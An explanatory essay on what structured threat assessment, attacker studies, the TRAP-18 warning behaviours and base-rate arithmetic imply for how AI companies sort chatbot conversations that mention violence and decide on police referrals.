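# What Structured Threat Assessment Teaches about AI Triage of Risky Requests

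## What threat assessors do and what AI companies have to sort

Threat assessment is the practice of gathering and weighing information about a person of concern to judge, and then reduce, the risk of targeted violence. Targeted violence is violence that someone plans against a chosen person, group or place, such as an assassination, a school shooting or an attack on a former workplace. The term excludes unplanned violence, such as a spontaneous fight outside a bar. The United States Secret Service developed the method to protect presidents, and police forces, schools and employers have since adapted it.

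AI companies face a similar problem. Some chatbot users write about hurting others, and the company has to decide what the chatbot should answer, whether staff should read the conversation and whether to call the police. These decisions became urgent after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that in April 2026 the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, apologised to the town because the company had not alerted police to an account it had banned.

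### From protecting presidents to preventing attacks

The Secret Service has guarded the president full time since 1902 but built up its own research on attackers much later. According to its guide for state and local police, *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), the agency was advised at a 1981 conference with behavioural scientists to set up a research arm. In 1992 it began the Exceptional Case Study Project, which examined serious assassination cases and gave the field the term "targeted violence". It added a permanent unit, the National Threat Assessment Center, in 1998.

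*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) presented the approach to ordinary police officers, who were unfamiliar with it. A detective usually starts with a crime and looks for the person who committed it, whereas a threat assessor starts with a person someone is worried about, often before anyone has broken a law. A crime may never follow. The 1995 definition of targeted violence covered threats to a particular individual or group. The Secret Service's current definition adds locations, so it also covers someone who intends to attack a school or a crowd without caring who is there.

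In current practice, a case typically begins when a relative, colleague, teacher or patrol officer reports a concern. If anyone's life is in immediate danger, the police respond at once and the assessment is done later. Otherwise, the unit checks whether the report contains anything to follow up. An assessor may then open a preliminary inquiry, which involves talking to whoever made the report and to the person of concern, checking criminal records and looking at public social media posts. That may be enough to close the case. If the concern persists, the unit usually carries out a full assessment. It interviews the person at length, speaks to family, friends, neighbours, employers or classmates, and collects records from courts, workplaces, schools and mental health services.

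Assessors consult so many sources because people behave differently at home, at work and online, and because any single record can mislead. The Secret Service gives the example of a man who has a long history of stalking women but whose police file might show only one charge of trespassing.

The assessors then weigh what they have found under twenty themes. Six concern the person's circumstances, such as recent losses. Eleven concern behaviour, such as fixations or preparations for an attack. The remaining three are motive, alarm among people who know the person, and access to weapons. The agency does not want units to use the themes as a checklist, and it rejects demographic profiles altogether. In *Threat Assessment*, a later article with the same main title, Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) pointed out that a profile of the presidential assassin as a man would rule out the women who have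 tried to kill a president. Assessors focus on whether recent behaviour suggests that the person is moving towards an attack or away from one.

The next step is management, which can mean prosecution or the removal of firearms, but can equally mean help with finding work, treatment for drinking, or a relative who agrees to lock the guns away. The unit reviews the plan as circumstances change and closes the case, with written reasons, once the person no longer seems to pose a risk. The Secret Service calls this prevention and expressly denies that it is prediction. The agency concedes that it would be very difficult to measure whether a unit had prevented an attack. When a case ends without violence, the unit may have averted an attack, or the person may never have been going to do anything.

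### Making a threat and posing a threat

People make a threat when they say or write that they will do harm. They pose a threat when their behavior shows intent and a growing capacity to do harm. Fein and colleagues wrote that some people who make threats end up posing them, many do not, and some people who pose a threat never make one.

Fein and colleagues gave no figures for "some" and "many", though later case studies of attackers supplied some. Even without figures, the propositions imply that a unit will overlook people who prepare in silence if it waits for a threat, and will spend its time on people who were only venting if it treats every threat as a plan.

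People who are planning an attack may tell relatives, friends or co-workers even if they say nothing to the target, as Borum and colleagues noted. Threat assessors call it leakage when someone tells a third party, on purpose or not, of an intent to do harm. They also watch for warning behaviours, observable changes such as planning or fixation that research links with approaching targeted violence.

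Chatbot conversations fit these categories awkwardly. A user who writes a furious message about killing a boss makes a threat but may not pose one. Someone who does pose a threat may calmly ask where a named person lives and when they leave the house, without using any threatening words. A confession typed to a chatbot may not count as leakage, since the user may not think of it as telling anybody.

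### Three ways of judging risk

Unstructured judgment is an expert's opinion reached without a fixed list of factors or procedure, as when a psychiatrist interviews a patient and draws on experience to judge the patient dangerous. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014), in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, credit the approach with speed, flexibility and attention to the individual. They object that two clinicians may consider quite different things, that one clinician may consider different things with different patients, and that an outsider cannot easily see how a clinician reached an opinion.

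An actuarial tool combines scored factors by a fixed rule into a risk figure or category. The review protocol *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?* explains that developers pick factors that correlate statistically with later violence and set the weight of each in advance. The assessor scores the items, adds them up and reads the risk from a table, so the same scores always give the same result. The figure describes how often people with these characteristics go on to be violent within a given period. It does not settle whether a particular person will be violent, how soon, or how badly. The correlations also don't have to make sense. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite a finding that people who had killed a woman reoffended less often than people who had killed a man, which would mean giving a killer a lower risk score if the victim was a woman.

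In structured professional judgment, the assessor rates a fixed list of evidence-based factors. Each factor has a written definition, and the assessor usually marks it as absent, partly present or present. The assessor can add factors specific to the case. The assessor then develops a formulation, an account of how these factors might combine to produce violence, against whom and over what period. After that, the assessor uses judgment rather than a total score to decide on a plan and whether concern is low, medium or high. Roychowdhury and Adshead favour this approach on ethical grounds because it gives the patient reasoning to examine and contest, though they accept that it is not necessarily more reliable or valid than the alternatives. They consider it harmful to tick off the list and skip the formulation and the plan.

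The Secret Service's method resembles structured professional judgment but is not a form of it. Its agents do not use structured judgment tools or sort people into low, medium and high categories. The agency tells local units that they may do both, provided that any tool they use has been shown to work for targeted violence specifically. Most research on these tools comes from studies of psychiatric patients and convicted offenders, and Borum and colleagues questioned how well it would apply to people who plan an attack on a workplace or a public figure.

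Four quantities help describe how well a method sorts people. The base rate is how common an outcome is in the population being assessed, and it means little without a specified kind of violence and time period. Sensitivity is the share the method flags among people who will act violently. Specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among people who will not. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to act violently, and an investigator looking at a flagged person most wants to know this value. It depends on the base rate as well as the method, so a tool that works tolerably well on a secure hospital ward can produce mostly false alarms among the general public.

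### Where a company sorts a conversation

AI triage is the sorting of conversations by how much concern they warrant. It happens at several points. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a typical sequence, though companies differ in the details.

The model does the earliest sorting whenever it replies. Besides answering in full or refusing, it can, for instance, discuss a past attack as history and leave out anything that would work as an instruction. Meanwhile, automated monitors scan what users write and how they use their accounts. Some monitors are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Others are AI models that reason about the text, or simple blocklists. When a monitor detects a possible problem, it raises a flag, which sends the conversation or account to further review.

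A flag establishes very little, because a thriller writer or someone reporting a threat they had received could trigger one. Human reviewers therefore read the flagged passage together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the matter, act on it or pass it up for closer investigation. The company may then close the account. In a few cases it makes a referral, an unprompted report about a user to the police or another outside body.

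A referral differs from a response to a government request because the company makes the first contact, and the police may never have heard of the person before. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, another 620 for non-content data, and 28 emergency requests.

### What to answer and whom to tell

These stages involve two separate decisions, one about what information the model gives the user and the other about what information the company discloses about the user. Speaking of a chatbot "handling" a dangerous user can obscure the difference.

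Decisions about how to reply and whether to refer a user to the police go wrong in different ways. An overly permissive reply may give someone the means to do harm, while an overly strict one fails the student, the novelist and the person frightened of a former partner. A mistaken referral can bring police to the door of someone who was venting, and a missed one can leave a victim without warning. The two decisions also don't have to match. A company can refuse a request without telling anyone, and it may have good reason to call the police about a user who asks for nothing dangerous but mentions in passing a plan to hurt someone.

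Deciding whether to refer someone also requires more knowledge about that person than deciding how to reply. Many people send a model much the same message, so a reply works like a rule for all of them. The model can reasonably withhold something that one asker in many thousands would misuse, without accusing anyone. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets the model decline a task without giving a reason, provided it is open about not helping. A referral can't be justified in the same way because it concerns one person, and the fact that a few senders of a message would be dangerous is weak evidence that this one is.

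The decisions may also belong to different parties. The title of Brinsa (2026), *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes that division. The same evidence can still inform both decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would answer more conservatively when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. But neither a guarded answer nor a ban, which removes the user's access, alerts anyone outside the company.

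### What each side can see

An AI company has text, sometimes a great deal of it. Fein and colleagues listed journals and letters among the material an assessor should try to obtain, and a company may start with something similar. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports the arrest of a woman who had treated Claude like a diary. The arrest report describes an automated flag and a human review, though Anthropic had not confirmed the case. The length of the record also matters because, as OpenAI observes, a message that looks harmless alone can look worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations.

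An AI company cannot interview people who know the user. Borum and colleagues list ten questions for an investigation, and a long chat history may help answer many of them: what the person wants, what they have told others, whether they dwell on earlier attacks, and whether a recent loss has left them desperate. It gives almost no help with two others, which are whether the person's account matches what they actually do and whether the people around them are afraid. The company has only the user's word about their access to weapons.

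A model can ask questions, a little as an assessor does in an interview. But an assessor in someone's living room also sees the room and the person's face, and afterwards checks the answers with other people. Even with these advantages, Fein and colleagues advised care, because an interview can feed a fixation or convince a desperate person that time is running out.

A company may not be able to identify the person behind an account. Assessors also face this difficulty. Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks* describes anonymous online threats as harder to identify, assess and track, and the Secret Service accepts that a unit may take no further action on one it cannot trace, because there is nothing to investigate. Many of an assessor's cases, however, start with somebody who knows the person and has become worried. Software flags messages from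 strangers automatically, so nobody who knows the user has first judged whether there is cause for concern.

Missing information of this kind is no reason to assume low risk. Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2026), in *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, studied 517 young people admitted to psychiatric units and residential care. Staff filled in a twelve-item checklist at intake, with "don't know" as a possible answer, and later recorded any violence or threats. Of the young people for whom staff answered "don't know" on lack of empathy, 17.4 per cent had a recorded incident, compared with 6.5 per cent of those for whom staff had ruled it out. The difference remained after adjusting for sex and type of institution. Eight of the other eleven items showed a difference in the same direction, but none of these was statistically significant, so the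 result is suggestive at best, and these young people are very different from chatbot users. The distinction between "don't know" and "no" still applies to chatbot users, though. If a user's chats never mention a gun or an earlier assault, the correct entry for both is "don't know".

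## Studies of attackers and of people who make threats

Most of what threat assessors know about targeted violence comes from studies of people who committed it. Researchers pick a set of attacks, gather the police files and work out what the attackers said and did in the months before. Far fewer studies start with people who made threats and track what they did afterward, or compare people who took a further step with people who did not. The findings can seem to conflict. People who attack public figures almost never threaten them first, yet in one large Australian study, close to half of the people convicted of threatening to kill committed violence within the next ten years.

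### What attackers did beforehand

The Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Forty-three carried out an attack, and the other forty came close without completing one. The targets included presidents, judges, business executives and entertainers. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) summarised the results for local police.

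The agency then worked with the US Department of Education to study school attacks in the same way. Their Safe School Initiative, which Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues published in 2002, examined 37 attacks by 41 current or recent students between 1974 and 2000.

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI report, examined people who open fire in a public place while police or bystanders can still affect the outcome. It began with 160 incidents between 2000 and 2013 and kept 63 for which the police files held enough about the attacker's life, leaving out shootings that looked spontaneous, such as fights that got out of hand. The 63 were not representative of the 160, because they killed more people on average and more often took place in schools or places of worship and ended in the attacker's suicide.

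Direct threats were much more common in some of these samples than in others. None of the 43 people who attacked a public figure had threatened that target beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 people in that study had threatened either the target or the police. In the Safe School Initiative, 17 per cent of the attackers had threatened a target directly. But among the 40 active shooters who had a particular person or group in mind, 22 (55 per cent) had threatened or confronted them.

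Part of the gap comes from how threats were defined. Silver and colleagues counted a confrontation meant to intimidate as a threat even if the attacker never put it into words. The relationship between attacker and victim probably matters too, because people who see their targets every day have many more occasions to threaten them. Someone who attacks a president has usually never met the president, whereas 73 per cent of the active shooters had a known connection with the place they attacked, often a workplace or a school.

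Of the 22 shooters who threatened or confronted a target, 21 did so in person and only three did so in writing or electronically. Silver and colleagues suggest that people planning an attack avoid written threats because these tend to bring police and extra security.

Attackers were much more likely to reveal their intentions to somebody else than to the target. Two-thirds of the people in the Exceptional Case Study Project had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack. That figure includes people who wrote about it only in a journal or diary, so it covers more than leakage. In about four-fifths of the school attacks in the Safe School Initiative, at least one other person, usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling, knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack.

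The FBI found leakage in 35 of its 63 cases, or 56 per cent. Seven of the eight attackers under 18 had leaked their intent, compared with 28 of the 55 adults. The leakage was often vague. One attacker, for example, talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". In the 40 cases with a specific target, the leakage concerned that target only 16 times. People had reported some kind of worrying behaviour to the police in 41 per cent of all the cases, but Silver and colleagues found no bystander who had reported leakage.

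Nearly all of these attackers had planned. Fein and Vossekuil describe people whose ideas of assassination developed over weeks, months or years. Some rehearsed, and many considered more than one target. The FBI found some evidence of planning in every case, but could establish how long it took for only 34 attackers, 26 of whom had planned for a week or longer. Buying weapons and other equipment usually took less time. A little under half of the attackers whose timing was known spent a week or more on it.

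Planning that other people could have noticed was less common. The U.S. Secret Service's summary for schools, *What Is A Behavioral Threat Assessment In School* (2025), reports that half of attackers engaged in observable planning, although most had caused earlier concern about safety. Only nine of the 63 shooters the FBI studied had approached or watched their target beforehand, and only six had researched the site. Silver and colleagues think this is because most of them already knew the place and the people in it. Attackers without a connection to the site were significantly more likely to study it. A chatbot company that looked for questions about a building's layout would therefore be more likely to notice an attacker from outside than one who worked there.

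The newer reports from the Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center (NTAC) use larger or more specialised samples. *NTAC Resources for Preventing Targeted Violence* (2023) lists a study of 41 school attacks between 2008 and 2017. *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) analyses 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020. In October 2026 the center published its first report on workplaces, which covers 50 attacks from the same five years.

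According to ABC News' *What perpetrators of workplace violence have in common* (2026), nearly three-quarters of the workplace attackers had behaved in ways that caused concern, including threatening statements, stalking and violence towards partners or relatives. Fifty-three per cent had a history of domestic violence, compared with just over 40 per cent of attackers in the wider study of mass attacks. Half of the attackers who were employees had disciplinary records.

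About two-thirds of the workplace attackers had also faced criminal charges before. Only 35 per cent of the adults in the FBI's sample had a criminal conviction, and few of those convictions were for violence. The figures don't contradict each other, because not everyone who is charged is convicted, and the attacks differ in kind and period. They suggest that neither having a criminal record nor lacking one reliably indicates whether someone will attack.

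### Why attacker studies cannot show who will attack

All of these studies select on the outcome, because they include only people who attacked or came close to attacking. They can therefore show how many attackers made a threat first, but not how many people who make threats go on to attack, which is what an assessor needs to know when evaluating a threat.

Suppose ten people carry out attacks in a country in one year, and five of them threatened their targets first. If twenty people in the country made threats that year, one in four of them attacked somebody. If fifty thousand people made threats, one in ten thousand of them did. Researchers who studied only the ten attackers would report in both cases that 50 per cent had made threats. They could use Bayes' rule to calculate the proportion of people making threats who go on to attack, but only if they also knew how common attacks and threats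 were.

The same problem affects every other finding about attackers. The active shooters in the FBI's study had an average of 3.6 sources of stress in the year before the attack, and about half had money troubles. Many people who never hurt anyone also have several sources of stress or money troubles. Silver and colleagues compared the shooters with the general population or other criminals only on mental health and suicidal behaviour, and they warn readers not to use the behaviours in the study as a checklist or as predictors.

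Hindsight also makes an attacker's behaviour look more distinctive than it is. After a shooting, detectives interview everybody who knew the attacker and read whatever the attacker wrote. A colleague may then remember that the attacker argued with a supervisor more than other people did, but nobody investigates the other employees who argue with supervisors. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and say that many of the behaviours that bothered people would not have suggested deadly violence to a reasonable observer at the time.

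A finding of zero is more informative, because if no attacker had threatened the target, then nobody who threatened a target went on to attack it. But the Exceptional Case Study Project's finding of zero does not prove that threats to public figures are harmless. Fein and Vossekuil point out that a prompt response to a threat may have prevented or deterred many people from acting. A study of attacks leaves out those that the police stopped early enough, so it undercounts serious threats that prompted a response.

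Studying foiled plots helps with this, but it introduces another bias. The U.S. Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* examined 67 disrupted plots against schools. Researchers can learn from these cases what led people to report a plan and what happened next. But a plot enters the sample only if somebody finds out about it, often because a plotter talked, so leakage is bound to look common. A sample of completed attacks leaves out the cases in which leakage led to an effective response. Neither sample includes students who talked about an attack but never meant it.

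### Following people who threaten public figures

To learn how well threats predict later action, researchers need to study people who made threats and did nothing more. Public figures receive enough disturbing mail to provide such cases. In 1991 Dietz and colleagues published two studies of threatening and otherwise inappropriate letters, one covering 86 people who wrote to members of Congress and the other covering 214 who wrote to Hollywood celebrities. In each study, half of the writers had gone on to seek a face-to-face encounter with the person they wrote to.

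Threats did not help identify the people who sought an encounter. In one sample they made no difference, and in the other, writers who made threats were less likely to turn up than those who wrote strange or inappropriate letters without a threat. Scalora and colleagues later examined contacts with members of Congress recorded by the Capitol Police and also found that threatening language did not distinguish the people who approached.

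These comparisons improve on attacker studies, but they measured approaches rather than attacks. Attacks on politicians and film stars are too rare for a sample of a few hundred letter writers to contain many. Most people who approach a celebrity do not want to hurt them, and a factor that predicts an approach might not predict violence. Dietz and colleagues also chose equal numbers of people who approached and people who did not, so their results cannot show what share of letter writers will approach.

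Official case numbers suggest that concerns about public figures rarely end in violence. Axios' *Secret Service threat cases soar 40%* (2026) reports that the Secret Service had investigated about 10,000 threat cases by late July 2026, roughly 40 per cent more than at the same point in 2025. GAO, the congressional watchdog, lists three recent incidents involving people under the agency's protection: an assassination attempt in July 2024, an alleged attempt in April 2026 and a shooting near the vice president's motorcade in May 2026.

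The two sets of numbers cover different populations, since a person can attack without ever being the subject of a case. The agency also intervenes in the cases it investigates. Axios reports that its mental health interventions, including referrals and hospital commitments, had risen tenfold in a year. Some of the people who received them might otherwise have become violent. Even so, very few cases can be ending in an attack.

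### Following people convicted of threatening to kill

The findings differ when the person who makes the threat knows the victim. Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007), in *Threats to kill*, traced the 668 people whom courts in the Australian state of Victoria had convicted of making threats to kill in 1993 and 1994. They found later records for 613 and used the police database to see what these people had done over the next ten years.

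Of the 613, 44 per cent were later convicted of a violent offence, a category that included assault, rape and murder. Nineteen people, or 3 per cent, committed a homicide, and another eight were convicted of attempted murder. Warren and colleagues calculate that the homicide rate was more than a hundred times that expected by chance. They note that an older study of 100 psychiatric patients who had threatened to kill found a similar rate, with three homicides within five years.

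For 60 per cent of the 613, the threat was a fairly minor part of the conduct that brought them to court. The more telling group is the 207 people whose threat was their only or most serious offence and who did not go to prison for it. A third of them, 68 people, later committed a violent offence, compared with half of those who had also committed a more serious offence and stayed out of prison. The homicide rates in the two groups were almost identical, at 2.4 and 2.7 per cent.

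A threat on its own can still be a bad sign. Warren and colleagues wrote their article partly to dispute earlier claims that threats have little or no value in predicting violence, and their results rule this out as a general claim. The results are compatible with the milder view of Fein and colleagues that many people who make threats do not pose a threat, since more than half of the 613 people studied had no further conviction for violence in ten years.

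The 44 per cent is the share of people who committed any violent offence over a decade, not the share who carried out their threats, and much of that violence may have been impulsive. Eighty-five of the original victims, or 14 per cent, suffered a further offence by the same person, but for some of them this was stalking or another death threat. Nineteen of the 613 people eventually killed someone. Five of them, fewer than one in a hundred of the whole group, killed the person they had threatened, and the other 14 killed someone else.

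This suggests that the threat is less an announcement of a plan than evidence about the person who made it, who may have a long record of getting into violent situations. Barnes, Gordon and Hudson (2001), in *Crime of Threatening to Kill*, reviewed 102 people in New Zealand charged with threatening to kill or seriously injure someone. Almost two-thirds had a record of violence and 72 per cent had an earlier criminal conviction. Warren and colleagues had no comparison group of similar offenders who had not made threats, so they could not show how much the threat itself would have helped to predict later violence.

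Warren and colleagues looked for what distinguished the people who became violent. Substance misuse, mental disorder and a first conviction at a young age were all associated with higher risk. Having no criminal record before the threat was too, which is surprising because most violence research finds the opposite. Other researchers would need to replicate this result before assessors relied on it. Warren and colleagues caution clinicians against being reassured by a patient's peaceful past after a serious death threat.

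A statistical model that combined these factors had a sensitivity of 67 per cent, a specificity of 71 per cent and a positive predictive value of 64 per cent. It missed a third of the people who became violent, and over a third of the people it flagged did not become violent. Even these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same people they had used to build it. The results also depended on a population in which nearly half became violent, a far higher proportion than among chatbot users.

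### Whom the threat is about

Most people in the Victorian study had threatened someone they knew. The target was a partner or family member in 38 per cent of cases and an acquaintance or co-worker in 36 per cent. Strangers made up 6 per cent, and only one person had threatened a public figure. For most of the rest, the police database did not show the relationship.

The relationship between the threatener and the target is probably part of the reason threats seem so much more strongly linked to violence in this study than in the studies of letters to public figures. Someone who lives or works with the target has access, a shared history and repeated occasions for conflict. Warren and colleagues add that research on stalking, where the two people often know each other, has been contradictory but on balance favours a link between threats and violence. In a separate, unpublished analysis of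 homicides in Victoria, they found a strong association between being killed and having earlier reported a death threat from the killer.

The comparison is imperfect, however. Warren and colleagues did not report later violence separately for threats to partners, acquaintances and strangers, and their study differed from the letter studies in almost every other respect. The letter studies covered people who had written something disturbing, whether or not it frightened anyone. To be convicted in Victoria, an offender had to have frightened the victim, and in practice the victim had to go to the police. Surveys in Britain, the United States and Australia suggest that only about 30 per cent of people who receive a frightening threat go to the police. Victims may well report the threats that worry them most, which would raise the rate of later violence among the people convicted.

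This evidence suggests that a threat to a stranger or public figure is by itself a weak sign of coming violence, while a threat to a partner, relative or colleague can be a serious warning, particularly if it has frightened the person threatened. The workplace attackers' histories of domestic violence fit with this. In one attack in the Secret Service's report, a man went to the school where his estranged wife taught and killed her and a pupil.

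An AI company can often tell from a conversation whether a user is talking about a senator or a former girlfriend, and it has good reason to be more concerned in the second case. But it cannot simply apply the Victorian figures to its users. A user who tells a chatbot that they are going to kill a former partner has not frightened that person, who may not know about it. The medium also differs. Where Warren and colleagues knew how the threat was delivered, 87 per cent of offenders had spoken it in person, 9 per cent had used the telephone, and only five people had written a letter. The evidence that threats can predict violence therefore comes almost entirely from threats people made aloud to somebody they knew.

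### The eight warning behaviours

Because threats are a mixed guide, assessors give more attention to behaviour. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed eight warning behaviours, which Meloy later built into the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. This is a structured professional judgment instrument for assessing people who might commit terrorist violence alone. The assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown.

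Pathway behaviour is research, planning or preparation for an attack, or a first step in carrying it out. A man with a grudge against his former manager shows this behaviour if he starts to note when she arrives at work and leaves.

Fixation is a preoccupation with a person or cause that keeps growing while the rest of life deteriorates. Many people are angry about a court ruling, but someone who spends every evening compiling a file on the judge, talks about nothing else, and loses friends and then a job over it may be fixated.

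Identification means taking on the role of a warrior or modelling oneself on earlier attackers. A teenager might begin to dress like a past school shooter and describe himself as a soldier. Being interested in military history or owning weapons for sport would not qualify.

Novel aggression is a first act of violence unrelated to the eventual target. The person may be testing whether they are capable of it. For example, someone with no history of violence might suddenly assault a stranger.

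An energy burst is an increase in the number or variety of activities connected with the target, usually in the last days or weeks before an attack. A woman who has sent a company one complaint a month might start calling every day, visiting the building and settling her affairs.

The list also includes leakage. An employee who tells a cousin that the people at the office will soon be sorry has shown leakage, even if the employee didn't mean it as a warning.

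Last resort behaviour is a sign that the person feels trapped and sees violence as the only option left. A father who has lost a final custody appeal might write that he has tried everything, that time has run out and that he no longer cares what happens to him.

A directly communicated threat is one made to the target or to the police before an attack. If the employee in the earlier example messages the manager "I will kill you", that is a direct threat and not leakage.

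The TRAP-18 adds ten longer-term characteristics that are much less specific to an approaching attack: a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join an extremist group, dependence on an online community, frustrated career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, unusual creativity, and a history of criminal violence. Meloy derived them from research on terrorism and two decades of casework. The usual guidance is to monitor a person who shows only these characteristics, and to start actively managing the case once even one of the eight warning behaviours appears.

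### How well the behaviours separate attackers from others

Studies of attackers can show that warning behaviours are common before attacks, but testing whether those behaviours distinguish attackers from other people requires a comparison group. In *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern* (2014), Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues compared nine German school shooters with 17 students who had worried people around them but had no intention of acting violently. Pathway behaviour, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last resort behaviour were all significantly more common among the shooters, and the differences were large. Leakage, energy bursts and direct threats did not distinguish the groups as clearly.

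That result makes sense because students usually come to a school's attention for something they said, so leakage and threats are likely to be common in both groups. The same would apply to chatbot users whom an automated monitor has flagged for violent language. Since they were all flagged for that language, it would do little to distinguish higher-risk users from the rest.

With only 26 students, the study is too small to give dependable figures for any one behaviour. It may have missed real differences. It may also have exaggerated the ones it found, because investigators know far more about a student who has carried out a shooting than about one who caused a brief alarm. Meloy and colleagues later compared terrorist attackers with other people of national security concern, and again found that some TRAP-18 items separated the groups and others did not. Because researchers in such studies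 decide how many attackers to include, the results cannot show how likely a person with a given behaviour is to attack.

Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, describe the TRAP-18 as reliable and valid for professional use and cite several reviews in support. They disclose that Meloy, a co-author, owns the instrument and earns income from it. Independent comparisons between attackers and people who only looked dangerous would be stronger evidence.

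### Which behaviours a chat log could show

Fixation, identification and last resort behaviour could show up in a chat log. A user may bring up the same person night after night, write admiringly about an earlier attacker, or say that there is no other way out. The company could count how often a user mentioned a judge, for example, but would have only the user's word on whether they had lost a job or a marriage because of the obsession.

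Leakage is less straightforward, because a confession to a chatbot resembles a diary entry as much as a remark to a friend. The Exceptional Case Study Project counted both when it found that two-thirds of its subjects had expressed their intentions. The FBI's study also counted journals and other writings as places where leakage can appear.

The company would not normally see a directly communicated threat, because such threats go to the target or the police. It might see a draft if the user asked for help wording it, but it could not tell whether the user sent the threat.

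Pathway behaviour could appear as questions about a target's movements or about how earlier attackers prepared. In the FBI's sample, 13 of the 63 shooters were known to have studied past attacks, and the true number may be higher because in almost half of the cases the files did not show whether the shooter had done so. Buying equipment, visiting a site and practising would be invisible unless the user mentioned them. An energy burst might appear as a sudden run of messages about one person, but a user who is busy preparing might equally stop writing. Detecting novel aggression would almost always require a police record, a witness or a confession.

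Acklin and colleagues describe a person who had sent emails to a range of targets and posted on social media. Two experienced assessors, working from an anonymised case file, marked fixation, leakage and a directly communicated threat as present, and the other five warning behaviours as absent. An AI company would usually have less information than that file provided. A reviewer with only the person's chats might find the same three behaviours but would have much less basis for ruling out the other five.

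The FBI's findings also suggest that much of the relevant behaviour takes place offline. People noticed something worrying in what 60 of the 63 shooters said, what 54 physically did, what 17 wrote and what ten did online. The attacks took place between 2000 and 2013, before people could confide in chatbots, so the online share would probably be higher today.

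## The arithmetic of rare violence

A monitor that recognised every one of these behaviours in a chat log would still flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Very few users will attack anyone, so even a small error rate among everybody else produces more false alarms than there are attackers.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Vrieze's lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem* apply it to psychological tests. In words, the formula is:

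Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of the whole population that the method flags correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it flags by mistake.

The usual teaching example is breast cancer screening. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a scenario that Eddy put to about 100 doctors. A woman with a 1 per cent chance of having breast cancer gets a positive mammogram. The test detects 79.2 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90.4 per cent of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women with the same initial risk, ten have cancer, and about eight of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 95 also test positive. So about eight of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer, or 7.7 per cent. People who guess much higher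 are usually forgetting how many healthy women took the test.

### A worked example with 800 million users

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). Suppose a chatbot has exactly 800 million users, and one in 100,000 of them will attempt a serious planned attack on another person within a year. This rate is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true one. Suppose also that a detector classifies each user once a year, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity.

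- Future attackers: 800,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 8,000.
- Everyone else: 800,000,000 − 8,000 = 799,992,000.
- True flags: 90 per cent of 8,000 = 7,200. The detector misses the other 800 attackers.
- False flags: 1 per cent of 799,992,000 = 7,999,920.
- All flags: 7,200 + 7,999,920 = 8,007,120.
- Positive predictive value: 7,200 ÷ 8,007,120 = 0.0009, or 0.09 per cent.

About one flagged user in 1,112 would attempt an attack. A flagged user is ninety times likelier to do so than the average user, but the average was so low that the result is still tiny. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

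| Assumption changed | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | 7,999,920 | 0.09% (1 in 1,112) |
| Attackers ten times as common | 72,000 | 7,999,200 | 0.89% (1 in 112) |
| Sensitivity 99% | 7,920 | 7,999,920 | 0.10% (1 in 1,011) |
| Specificity 99.9% | 7,200 | 799,992 | 0.89% (1 in 112) |
| Specificity 99.99% | 7,200 | 79,999 | 8.3% (1 in 12) |

The positive predictive value depends mostly on the false alarm rate compared with the base rate, and catching more of the attackers barely changes it. A company can't choose how many of its users are dangerous, so it has to reduce false alarms. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000 is wrong about eleven of every twelve people it flags.

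Real monitors also have many more chances to make a mistake, because they check messages as they arrive. Mother Jones reported in April 2026 that ChatGPT was processing more than 2.5 billion queries a day. At that volume, a monitor that wrongly flagged one query in a million would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day, or more than 900,000 a year.

### What a second review adds

The usual remedy is to have somebody check the flags. It is easier to see how much this helps by using the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by this ratio. For the detector in the example, it is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90.

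In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate that raising a probability from 1 per cent to 10 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of 11, and that raising it to 50 per cent takes 99. They doubt that prediction tools can reach ratios that high. If the starting probability were one in 100,000, a detector would need a ratio of about 11,000 to reach 10 per cent and about 100,000 to reach 50 per cent.

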